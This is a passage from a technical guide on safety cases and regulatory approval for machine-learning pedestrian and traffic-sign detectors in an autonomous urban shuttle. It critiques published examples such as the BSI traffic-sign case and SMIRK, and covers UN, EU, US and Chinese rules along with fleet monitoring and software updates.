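| UL 4600 | safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle | Which measurements in service would show that a claim is wrong? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | the whole ADS | Does the perception argument support the argument for the vehicle? |

ISO 26262 requires code inspections and tests that exercise every part of the code. These work poorly for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned weights. A single image can exercise nearly all the code without showing whether the network recognises a wheelchair user. In workshops reported in *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), Swedish automotive experts confirmed that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of such networks. The standard still applies to the computer, the camera drivers and the code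 before and after the network.

Under ISO 21448, the team looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a detector weakness into a hazard. It tests known hazardous scenarios, then searches for unknown ones and estimates how likely the remaining ones are. If the risk is still too high, the team changes the system or restricts its use and repeats the process.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. It sets out principles for building an argument specific to each project. It does not set detailed requirements, such as a pass mark for a pedestrian detector, because AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Hazard analysis stays with the vehicle-level standards, so *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates battery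 charge, begins by identifying which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the network's developers to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the network meets its requirements in only part of its input space. This matters particularly for the shuttle because the operator can restrict the service in thick fog, for example, only if that team receives the detector's fog results.

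UL 4600 adds safety performance indicators, which *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes as measurements that engineers attach to individual parts of the safety case. For example, the team could count how often radar detects an object where the cameras report free space. A rising count would cast doubt on the claim about missed pedestrians before anyone is hurt.

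The safety case has to name the edition of every standard it uses. ISO/PAS 8800 refers to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, and the example in the next section cites the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. The first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. ISO/TS 5083, which has an annex applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, was still a draft then. At least one of these documents will probably change during a project that takes several years, so someone should check for new editions before each major review and record which differences affect the argument.

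### The BSI traffic-sign example

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a camera system that detects traffic signs. BSI, the British standards body, published the example to show how the steps fit together. It covers one pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times, and it leaves hardware faults and ordinary software errors to other work.

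The example begins at vehicle level with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which it doesn't state. From this number, the frame rate and the braking distance, the engineers derive requirements for the network:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Missed signs | detect stop signs in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 m on the planned path |
| False detections | apparently, report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one (the wording is ambiguous) |
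| Position | place stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position |
| Overall performance | mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Robustness | the same mAP across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign |

The data must meet five requirements. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's camera and contain only signs used on UK roads. Each bounding box must enclose the whole sign, including any hidden part. The dataset must also include equal numbers of images for every sign in the UK regulations, and images for every feasible combination of the conditions in the last row of the table.

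The engineers collected about 52,000 images of 43 sign classes in Germany and set aside 20% of each class for internal tests. They merged rare wildlife warnings into one class, discarded surplus speed-limit signs, and generated synthetic images where too few showed heavy rain. People outside the development team then built a separate verification set.

The order of work is sound, and an assessor can trace every requirement to some piece of evidence. But in several cases, the evidence doesn't show that the requirement is met.

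### Why the mAP limit doesn't establish the other requirements

A detector that finds 92% of stop signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.92. It passes the 0.90 limit but fails the requirement for 95% of frames. Raising the limit above 0.95 would prove that the detector reaches 95% recall at some confidence threshold, though not necessarily the one the vehicle uses.

The mAP limit doesn't control false detections well either. If every false detection has a lower confidence than every correct detection, average precision doesn't fall, but the vehicle will still brake for any false detection above its confidence threshold. The separate limit of 1% of frames is also lenient. At 30 frames a second, it allows 18 frames with a phantom stop sign every minute, so safety depends on later software that the example doesn't test.

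The position requirement is even harder to check with mAP, because mAP is based on IoU and the requirement is in metres. A box drawn 10% too small in both width and height has an IoU of 0.81, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If the software estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, it will place a sign 80 m away at 89 m, an error of 9 m when the limit is 1.2 m.

Hawkins says that the team must justify the mAP threshold against all three requirements, but the example doesn't include this justification. For position, the team would need to show that every box that breaks the distance limit also has too low an IoU. The box in the last paragraph is a counterexample, because it breaks the limit but has a high enough IoU. The check proposed in the example would only show the converse, that every box with too low an IoU also breaks the distance limit.

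The simplest fix is to drop mAP from the argument and test the three requirements directly, at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use. Even then, the 95%-of-frames requirement doesn't limit how often the detector misses any particular sign. A detector could meet it while missing one sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appears.

### German images for UK roads

The example removes German signs that UK roads don't have, which satisfies the requirement that the images contain only UK signs. However, it doesn't add the UK signs that German roads don't have. There are no images of those signs, so the requirement for equal numbers isn't met.

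Using German data for UK roads matters less for stop signs, which look much the same in both countries, than for speed limits. The UK uses miles per hour, and its common 40 sign is not among the seven speed signs in the German data that DeepCert used. Signs are also positioned differently because UK traffic drives on the left. In the example, images from a different camera are accepted on the grounds that its performance is comparable and its resolution identical, but no measurements are given.

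The dataset also has too few images. The stated levels of rain, fog, glare and the other conditions make 1,728 combinations, but each class of sign averages about 1,200 images, which is less than one per combination. Some combinations are impossible, however, and synthetic images can fill part of the gap.

The dataset's size and number of classes match those of a well-known public benchmark of German signs, in which each photograph is cropped to a single sign. If the example uses this benchmark, the images can't be used to test whether a detector would find a distant sign in a full street scene. A shuttle team that bought a detector trained abroad would face the same questions about people, vehicles and road layout, and removing what doesn't apply would resolve only half of them.

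### The haze test

The example's robustness evidence comes from DeepCert, a method for measuring how much haze, blur or contrast change an image classifier can withstand. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, create haze by mixing every pixel with one colour:

altered pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × haze colour.

The haze level ε ranges from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which turns it a single flat colour. For each image, the software searches for the level at which the classifier first gives the wrong answer. It tests the middle of the range, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats this until the range is narrow enough. The results show how accuracy falls as haze increases.

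In the BSI example, a network called Model 3b keeps its mAP at 0.90 or above up to ε = 0.5. But DeepCert tests classifiers, which name the sign in an image of a single sign. A detector also has to find the sign, draw a box around it and avoid reporting signs that aren't there, and the published method measures none of this. Paterson and colleagues also have a network called 3B, which classifies 98.4% of clean images correctly. It sorts 32 by 32 pixel images into seven speed limits and has no stop sign class. If this is the same network, the 0.90 figure was probably classification accuracy rather than mAP.

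Hawkins says that DeepCert provides both test and formal verification evidence. For traffic signs, Paterson and colleagues ran formal verification on only their two smallest networks, using 30 images. Those networks classified 82% and 85% of clean images correctly. Network 3B has only test results.

Testing can skip over a failure that formal verification would find. On a second dataset of everyday objects, testing suggested that one image was classified correctly up to a haze level of 0.365, but formal verification found an error at 0.072. The classifier got the image wrong from there to at least 0.15, right at 0.18 and wrong again at 0.365. The two methods agreed in the other cases, so such gaps may be rare, but a test result of "passed up to 0.5" doesn't show that the classifier is correct at every level below 0.5.

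It is also unclear how much fog ε = 0.5 represents. By the fog formula used for the shuttle's tests, a sign 80 m away loses half its contrast (ε = 0.5) when visibility is about 350 m, and 91% (ε = 0.91) when visibility is 100 m. The test therefore doesn't cover detecting signs at 80 m in thick fog, although the robustness requirement includes "high" fog. The example is also meant to show that the network detects signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but it reports no human results.

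Hawkins suggests that the vehicle might have to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The safety case would then need to state that limit in metres of visibility, and the vehicle would need a monitor that can measure visibility.

### SMIRK, an open pedestrian case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector, published with the code and 185 GB of images. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects detections that look too different from the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones.

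The team used AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces its own part of the argument. Together they require 34 items, such as test logs and justifications for the data. The resulting document was long, even though SMIRK's ODD covers only a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

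A company that had no part in training the network led the verification. The table compares the results with the requirements, before and after the safety cage was added.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
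| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

By the written requirements, the network alone fails because it produces too many false detections, and the system with the cage fails because it misses pedestrians in too many sequences. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the cage meets every requirement, but they allow two or more misses in 3% of sequences, while the written limit is 1%.

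The cage also made the system miss about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 m. The verification images show a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Without the cage, the system missed the woman in 74 images and the worker in 54. With it, the system missed the woman in 87 images and the worker in 2,600, nearly all of them within 50 m. All three pedestrians appeared in the same scenarios, so the misses come to between 8% and 9% of the worker's images at that range, above the 7% limit.

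Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately only for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case, and the results met the limits. The paper lists the missed detections of the worker but doesn't compare them with the limit. A likely cause of these misses is that the cage learned what is normal from three figures in casual or office clothes. The cage also keeps treating anything it has rejected once as an anomaly, so one wrong rejection can hide a person for the rest of the encounter. This design would be wrong for the shuttle, because the shuttle will meet road workers.

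The number of images makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 202,712 verification images with a pedestrian come from 1,848 scripted scenarios built from three pedestrian figures. In the system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and again when the testers varied the settings slightly. Two of the 25 ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit them at nearly its full speed of 16 m/s. Both count as passes because the requirement is that the car starts to brake.

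Borg and colleagues report many other limits. All pedestrians have the same simulated radar signature, the tests for false braking use only simple shapes such as cones and cubes, and SMIRK isn't designed for people sitting or lying on the road. The cage is switched off within 10 m because it is unreliable there. They say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's numbers don't transfer to the shuttle. Its camera has a 45-degree view with about 17 pixels per degree, compared with 6.7 for the shuttle's. Its 7% miss rate was defensible because a driver can still brake, but the shuttle has no driver. The structure of SMIRK's safety case is more useful. However, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that AMLAS has little tool support and focuses on development, so the shuttle team would have to add the part of the argument that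 covers years of operation.

### KI Absicherung

The German project KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") worked on pedestrian detection, with 28 partners and funding from the federal economics ministry. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, earlier German work on safety arguments for automated driving had not covered learned models in detail, and this project aimed to fill that gap with a rigorous, provable argument. It built on ISO 21448 because its main concern was functional insufficiencies.

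Fraunhofer points to the shortcomings of the networks and their scores, and to the lack of a logical structure linking results to a safety claim. The BSI example also lacks a structure linking its mAP results to a safety claim.

In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) finds that automated driving still has no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument, and calls applying ISO 21448 to perception an open question. In one of the dissertation's examples, a leading network stopped detecting the pedestrian directly in front of the car after random black and white pixels were added to the street photograph.

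Feifel's response is a network that recognises pedestrians by their body parts. During training, it learns a typical internal pattern for each part, so an assessor can see which parts led to a detection. This could help show that the detector relies on people's bodies rather than their surroundings, which ordinary test scores can't establish. A detector that has learned that people stand at crossings might do well in tests but miss someone between parked cars. If it responds to heads and legs, it is less likely to be relying on location in this way. But knowing why a detector found one person doesn't show how often it misses others, so the safety case would still need the statistical limit.

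### Objections to safety cases

The people who write a safety case set out to show that the system is safe, so confirmation bias may lead them to overlook evidence that it isn't. SMIRK shows that this can happen even in careful work. Reviewers from several organisations inspected the requirements and a separate company led the verification, yet the published case has two different limits for the same requirement and no check of the worker's results.

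Independent reviewers, the usual remedy, will share the authors' assumptions if they only check whether each box has evidence. It would be better to pay a second team to argue the opposite case. For the shuttle, that team would have full access to the test records and try to support the claim "this vehicle will hit a pedestrian within a year", and the authors would have to answer each point. Publishing the numbers also helps. Most manufacturers don't, but Borg and colleagues did, so anyone can find the mismatch in SMIRK's limits.

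A safety case can contain dozens of judgments, and a reader can't tell how likely its conclusion is to be true. If the conclusion depends on ten independent judgments and the team is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. But multiplying such figures gives false precision, because the 95% is usually a guess and one bad assumption can make several judgments wrong at once.

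A reasonable compromise is to use numbers where there are data and to monitor the assumptions behind them. The shuttle's limit of one miss in 10,000 assumes one encounter per hour. The operator can check this against logs from the first weeks, and if there are three encounters per hour, the limit has to tighten to one in 30,000. The assumption that only one miss in 100 injures someone is much harder to check. The operator can't wait for injuries, so it should investigate every known miss and record how close it came to causing an injury.

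Some driving systems use a single end-to-end network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, without producing a list of detected people. The safety case for such a system cannot claim that "the system reports a pedestrian by 17.7 m", because the system does not report pedestrians. Much of the evidence for a separate detector also no longer applies.

The team can write the requirement for the vehicle's behaviour instead. On a wet road, the shuttle must be braking fully by the time it is about 13.6 m from a standing pedestrian to stop with its 2 m margin. The statistics stay the same, but testing is harder. A recording doesn't change when the shuttle brakes, so the team needs a simulator or a test track. The team also can no longer tell from a failure whether the network missed the person or detected them and chose the wrong action.

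Developers can train an end-to-end driving network to output object bounding boxes as well. The boxes help developers find faults, but they prove little about safety unless the driving output depends on them. A separate radar or lidar channel that can stop the vehicle supports the safety case better, because developers can test it and make a safety claim about it without understanding the main network.

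The standards offer limited help here. ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning in general and doesn't detail particular methods. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds a related gap, judging both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

### A checklist for finding missing links

An assessor can start with one requirement whose failure could kill someone, trace it to the raw test records, and ask these questions along the way.

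1. **Could a system meet the lower requirement and fail the one above it?** Try to invent one. If this takes only a few minutes, the team needs a different requirement or a direct test of the upper one.
2. **Do the requirement and the evidence count the same thing?** Look for a limit per encounter supported by results per frame, or a limit in metres supported by IoU.
3. **Is the limit the same everywhere?** Compare the requirement, the test plan and the results table, and ask who approved any change and whether they had already seen the results.
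4. **Did the team test what the vehicle runs?** Check the network file, number format, chip, confidence threshold and image settings. Every monitor that can reject a detection must have been active.
5. **Can someone convert each test condition into a physical one?** "Haze 0.5" or "medium rain" needs an equivalent in visibility or rainfall before anyone can compare it with the ODD.
6. **How many different people, places and days are in the data?** Ignore the number of images. Then compare each group with the limit separately, including groups the team didn't expect to be difficult.
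7. **Does the method apply to this kind of network?** Read the original paper to see whether it tested detectors or classifiers, what size of image it used, and which results are proofs.
8. **What happened to each known failure?** It should have led to a redesign, a limit on the ODD, a monitor or a signed acceptance of the risk. An entry in a log isn't enough.
9. **Which assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong?** Ask for the measurement that would reveal the error in service, the value that triggers action, and the name of the person who can stop the shuttles.

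## Getting approval and keeping it

Once the safety case is complete, the shuttle team still needs permission to carry passengers. In many countries, a public authority must approve the vehicle type before anyone can sell it, and a city or transport authority then decides whether it may run on a particular route. Private testing companies also issue certificates, usually for a supplier's development process or for a component such as a chip. These certificates can support an application, but they don't authorize anyone to put a shuttle on the road.

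### What a private certificate shows

A process certificate means that auditors compared a company's processes with a standard, often ISO 26262, and found the reviews, tests and records it requires. The certificate is useful because a supplier that can't tell which version of its network is in which vehicle would struggle to get one. But the auditors may never have run the detector, and a well-organised company can still ship a detector that misses wheelchair users.

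A component certificate is closer to the product. A chip certified for integrity level D has strong protection against hardware faults, but this protection does not correct the network's own errors, such as an output that wrongly indicates the road is empty.

Component certificates usually come with conditions of use, which the assessor should read most closely. For example, a camera module's certificate may depend on the receiving software checking the number on each frame. If the shuttle's software skips this check, a frozen picture can go unnoticed even though both suppliers have their certificates. The assessor should also check that the version on the certificate matches the part in the vehicle.

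The same testing companies often also work for public authorities. EU rules let an approval authority have a technical service carry out the assessment, but the authority remains responsible for the approval. A testing company's logo in a supplier's brochure could refer to either kind of work, so the buyer has to ask which one it means.

UN experts are discussing an official approval for driving systems that a supplier sells to several vehicle makers. A British working paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, compares this with existing approvals for tyres and lights. Authorities could avoid reassessing the same system for every vehicle type. The paper also describes likely problems with splitting the requirements, withheld information and unclear legal responsibility, and it suggests still validating the system in the vehicle. That seems essential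 for fisheye perception, since a camera mounted 20 cm lower or behind a different bumper produces different images.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two texts have largely the same technical content but belong to different treaties.

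Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that approve vehicles before sale, including the EU states, Japan and South Korea. It is binding in countries that apply it, and the countries recognise each other's approvals. GTR No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTRs as non-binding templates.

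Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member governments on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force the same day, about 30 January 2027. For the GTR, the decisive step was the vote in June. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is then expected to start writing all or part of it into national law, and must give written notice if it can't. The GTR therefore has no single date on which it starts to bind a shuttle maker.

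Mutual recognition makes the first authority's work very important, because authorities elsewhere may never look for a gap it overlooks in the safety case. Switzerland asked whether a provision on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that merely receive an approved vehicle, and the British delegate answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

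The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and reducing risks from design through years of service. Auditors check this system, and according to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones on Mondaq, the obligations extend to suppliers and software developers. For the shuttle, this should mean that the camera maker can't change a lens coating without telling the team.

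The manufacturer also submits a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. Regulators audit the list of scenarios to check whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* stresses that no single validation method is enough. The manufacturer therefore needs separate evidence that the simulator matches reality, such as the comparison of real and simulated misses from the test-set work.

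Neither text prescribes fixed performance figures, such as a minimum recall or mAP. The system has to avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects, stay within its ODD and fall back safely when it can't continue. The shuttle team has to translate these obligations into perception requirements itself, which it does in its table of distances and miss limits for each sector. An authority could reject the limit of one missed encounter in 10,000, but there is no official figure to replace it.

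The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", which is an inexact standard. The shuttle's budget allows two serious pedestrian injuries per million hours, or one per 7.5 million km if it averages 15 km/h. The team would have to compare this rate with that of careful bus drivers on similar streets. Ordinary crash statistics also include drunk and distracted drivers, so matching the general average would not show that the system meets the standard.

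The benchmark is also more demanding for some tasks than for others. A careful driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down before any child appears, but a detector that reports only people doesn't give the planner the information it needs to do the same. Human drivers do badly close to the bodywork, where a bus driver can't see a child crouching below the windscreen. A team that used human performance as its limit there would be aiming too low. A proposal for the official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, allowing for national differences, which would at least give the assessor an explanation to challenge.

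**Networks that keep learning.** Bennett Jones lists a "prohibition on self-modifying AI", but describes it as an assumption that the software won't learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. An assumption and a ban can lead to different results in a dispute, so the team should go by the regulation's wording. Either way, a network that engineers retrain in the office, test and install as an update isn't learning in the vehicle. Automatic camera calibration is less clear because it changes where the software places pedestrians, though most engineers wouldn't call it learning. The team would do well to ask the authority before relying on it.

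The regulatory texts will keep changing. Another British paper identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan wants the experts to examine end-to-end networks, whose failures are hard to reproduce and explain. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two more rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, reasonably calls the rules a beginning and not the definitive validation of the technology.

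Urban shuttles might need their own vehicle category, according to experts who checked existing vehicle rules for automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The category determines which rules on brakes, seats and crash protection apply, so the team should settle the shuttle's category with the authority before building it.

### China, the EU and the United States

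| Rule | Status | Meaning for fisheye perception |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | expected in force about 30 January 2027 | approval before sale, based largely on audits and a safety case |
| GTR No. 26 | adopted 24 June 2026 | no direct duties until a country adopts it |
| China, GB 44721-2026 | mandatory from 1 July 2027 | excludes automated parking |
| EU, 2022/1426 as amended by 2026/481 | in force | approval before sale, with specific tests for valet parking |
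| US, federal | no general safety standard for ADS | the manufacturer certifies its own vehicle |

**China.** At the January 2026 meeting that approved the UN drafts, China's delegate said that the corresponding national regulation built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions. A safety case written for Regulation No. 185 would therefore be a useful start but probably not enough in China. GB 44721-2026 excludes automated parking, one of the main uses of surround-view fisheye cameras, so a parking supplier can't present compliance with it as evidence for its product.

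**The EU.** EU law has allowed fully automated vehicles since 2022, in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes unlimited numbers possible, but only for automated valet parking. The shuttle would still come under the small-series scheme, whose limit is high enough for a fleet of 100.

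The underlying regulation, available on EUR-Lex, covers the manufacturer's safety management, traffic scenarios, simulation results and the data to be reported once vehicles are in use. Member states still regulate local transport services, so a shuttle with an EU approval also needs permission for its route. The permission process is a good time for the city to ask about the route's darkest crossing, which the type approval may not have covered.

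Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI don't apply directly to the shuttle's detector, because the Act leaves safety components in vehicles to vehicle law. Instead, the Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The team therefore doesn't need a separate AI Act assessment for the detector, but other software in the service, such as a system that analyses passengers' faces, could still fall under the Act.

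The US does not require government approval before a vehicle is sold. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall if it finds a safety defect. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems as of March 2026. Self-certification to the existing standards therefore provides almost no evidence of whether a shuttle detects pedestrians.

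Those standards can still be an obstacle, because some are written for vehicles with manual controls. NHTSA is revising them, and according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) it published 14 final rules on 3 June 2026 to remove obsolete text. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on topics including safety cases, testing methods and behaviour after a crash, with comments open until 31 July 2027. A shuttle developer in the US can start service with much less documentation than in Europe, but it takes on more of the risk afterwards, as Cruise did.

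### Fixed tests near the vehicle

Older rules for driver assistance have fixed speeds and pass criteria. UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans, No. 151 covers detecting cyclists beside lorries and buses, and No. 159 covers detecting people in front of lorries and buses as they move off. The exact limits depend on the edition of each regulation. The EU's valet-parking tests are the closest equivalent for vehicles that drive themselves.

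| Test | Example conditions | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian braking (No. 152) | car at 20, 30 or 60 km/h, child dummy crossing at 5 km/h in good light | no contact at 20 or 30 km/h, reduced impact speed at 60 km/h |
| Blind spot (No. 151) | vehicle at up to 30 km/h, cyclist at up to 20 km/h, 0.9 to 4.25 m to the side | signal early enough for the driver to stop |
| Moving off (No. 159) | vehicle starting or creeping at up to 10 km/h, pedestrian or cyclist close in front | signal to the driver |
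| Starting a valet-parking trip (EU) | smallest relevant object placed around the parked car | car doesn't start |
| Covered or disconnected sensor (EU) | car driving itself at no more than 30 km/h | safe reaction, judged by the authority's criteria |

Two of these tests only require the system to signal the driver. The shuttle has no driver, so it needs to detect the same people and then stay where it is. A blind-spot certificate is therefore not enough evidence for driverless use, because the test leaves the response to the driver.

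The pedestrian-braking test matches the shuttle's speed and uses a child-sized target, so a failure would be alarming. A pass is weaker evidence, because the testers run each scenario only twice and may add a third run if one of the first two fails. On its own, a scenario would pass 97% of cars that miss one child in ten. The regulation also caps the share of failed runs across all pedestrian scenarios, which helps, but the shuttle's own limit is one miss in 10,000.

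Manufacturers also know the dummy, the speeds and the direction of approach in advance, so they can tune a system to the test without meaning to cheat, just by fixing whatever fails on the track. Passing doesn't prove robustness, because a track test covers only a handful of conditions and the detector may behave differently in others, such as when a child wears a hood or kneels.

The EU valet-parking tests suit fisheye cameras better because they begin with the area right around the parked car. Testers also place the smallest relevant object on the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind curves and on ramps, and use objects that are hard for the sensors, such as ones with little contrast against the background.

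The weak point is that the manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the manufacturer chooses a standing child 1.1 m tall, the car can pass without being tested with a child crouching at 60 cm. The authority sets the pass criteria and may demand further scenarios, so a good one will ask why the manufacturer didn't choose a smaller object, though a less experienced one may accept the choice.

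Small changes in the object's position matter too. For the upward ramp, the testers place the object within a metre of where the slope becomes constant. Suppose the ramp rises by 10%, the vehicle stands on level ground and its camera is 1 m high. If a person is 10 m away and 1 m up the ramp, their feet are 10 cm above the level ground. Software that assumes a flat road places them at 11.1 m, an error the vehicle could probably tolerate. If the person is 5 m up the ramp and still 10 m away, the software places them at 20 m. A car could therefore pass the prescribed test and still make the larger error when a person stands 4 m further up the ramp.

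The sensor tests leave similar gaps. A fully covered lens is much easier to notice than a small spot of dirt in the wrong place, and a cut data connection is easier to detect than a camera that keeps sending the same frame. The shuttle team should still run all of these tests, because a failure would reveal something seriously wrong. It should then use its own limits for dirt, delay and position to choose harder tests.

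### Reporting and watching the fleet

Under the UN rules, the duties that continue after approval include prompt reports of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and annual safety data, according to Bennett Jones. Reportable events include collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications. The US also requires reports of incidents involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. NHTSA has asked to renew that requirement for three years in a streamlined form.

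The vehicle also needs a data recorder. A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) set the recording interval for images at seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At full speed, the shuttle travels 58 m in the seven seconds before the event. In the Cruise collision, the interval would have included the moment when tracking became intermittent. The shuttle should store the detector's outputs and the network version with the images, because otherwise investigators can see the person but can't tell whether the software detected them.

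Mandatory reports will not capture most perception failures. The fleet of 100 shuttles has 500,000 encounters a year, so at the permitted miss rate it fails to detect 50 people a year. Under the risk budget's assumptions, one of these misses will cause a reported injury every two years, and the others may go unrecorded.

The operator therefore needs earlier warning signs. The European Commission tested several on recordings of ordinary drivers in the US, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%, and time to collision reached 83%. These measures worked fairly well for human driving but are less reliable for the shuttle. If its cameras miss a pedestrian, its log contains no distance to that pedestrian, and the encounter looks safe. The operator has to use a check that doesn't depend on the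 detector, such as the comparison with radar or a slower, larger network that searches the recordings overnight.

The operator should also decide in advance how many misses will trigger an investigation. The fleet has about 9,600 encounters a week, so at the permitted rate it should expect about one miss. If the operator investigates whenever it finds four or more in a week, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once a year. If a bad update raised the miss rate tenfold, the operator would have about a 99% chance of noticing within the first week. If the radar check finds only half of the misses, the chance falls to about 71%.

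Installing the update on five shuttles first limits the harm, but those five need 20 weeks to collect as much data as the full fleet collects in one. A sensible compromise is to run the new network on all 100 shuttles without letting it drive, compare its output with the old network's, and then switch over a few vehicles at a time. Someone also has to be able to undo the update quickly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that manufacturers keep an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The UN rules already require a way to disable the driving system remotely. Disabling 100 shuttles at once would strand their passengers wherever they were, so the recovery plan has to include safe places to stop.

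### Which evidence to renew after a change

UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to work out whether a software update affects an approved system before releasing it. When a manufacturer changes an approved vehicle, UN regulations usually let the authority extend the existing approval or ask for another test report. Either way, the team has to show which of its old results still hold.

The easiest way to handle changes is to record what each result in the safety case depends on: the lens, camera position, image settings, network file, chip, software versions and ODD. When one of these changes, the team can immediately list the affected results instead of arguing about whether the change is "minor".

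| Evidence | New lens | Retrained network | New chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | keep | keep | keep |
| Inference time | keep if image size is unchanged | measure again | measure again |
| Calibration and position error | renew | renew position error | rerun recordings |
| Missed encounters | new recordings | rerun unused recordings | rerun recordings |
| Bit-error tests | keep | renew | renew |
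| Dirt and drift monitors | renew | renew if they use the network's internal values | rerun recordings |
| Proofs and safety margins | renew | renew | check number formats |

If the chip or network changes, the team can test the new system on images it already has, replaying 30,000 recorded encounters in days. For a retrained network, these encounters have to come from the set kept out of development. A new lens changes the images themselves, so the old recordings are poor evidence for the new system, and computation cannot fully correct for the difference.

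In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a lighter approach for AI, which would regulate the manufacturer's processes for data, testing and change control so that authorities needn't approve each model update again. This would help because a developer might retrain a network every month, and no authority could assess each version in depth. But a manufacturer can follow good procedures and still produce a poor network. A workable version would let the manufacturer release updates on its own only if every group and sector passes limits agreed in advance, with the authority checking a sample of the records. An average score shouldn't be one of those limits, because it can hide a loss like the one for bicycles in the FPGA system.

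### A new lens on the shuttle

Suppose the supplier stops making the shuttle's 190-degree lens and offers a 210-degree one that fits the same housing. The sensor and the network stay the same. The supplier calls the new lens an improvement, and in one respect it is, because the same 1,280 pixels now cover a wider view.

| | Old lens | New lens |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per degree | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Adult at 17.7 m, pixels | 11 × 37 | 10 × 34 |
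| Position shift from a one-pixel error at 17.7 m | 0.8 m | 0.9 m |
| Distance at which an adult is 37 pixels tall | 17.7 m | 16.0 m |
| Side camera's view beyond straight ahead | 5° | 15° |

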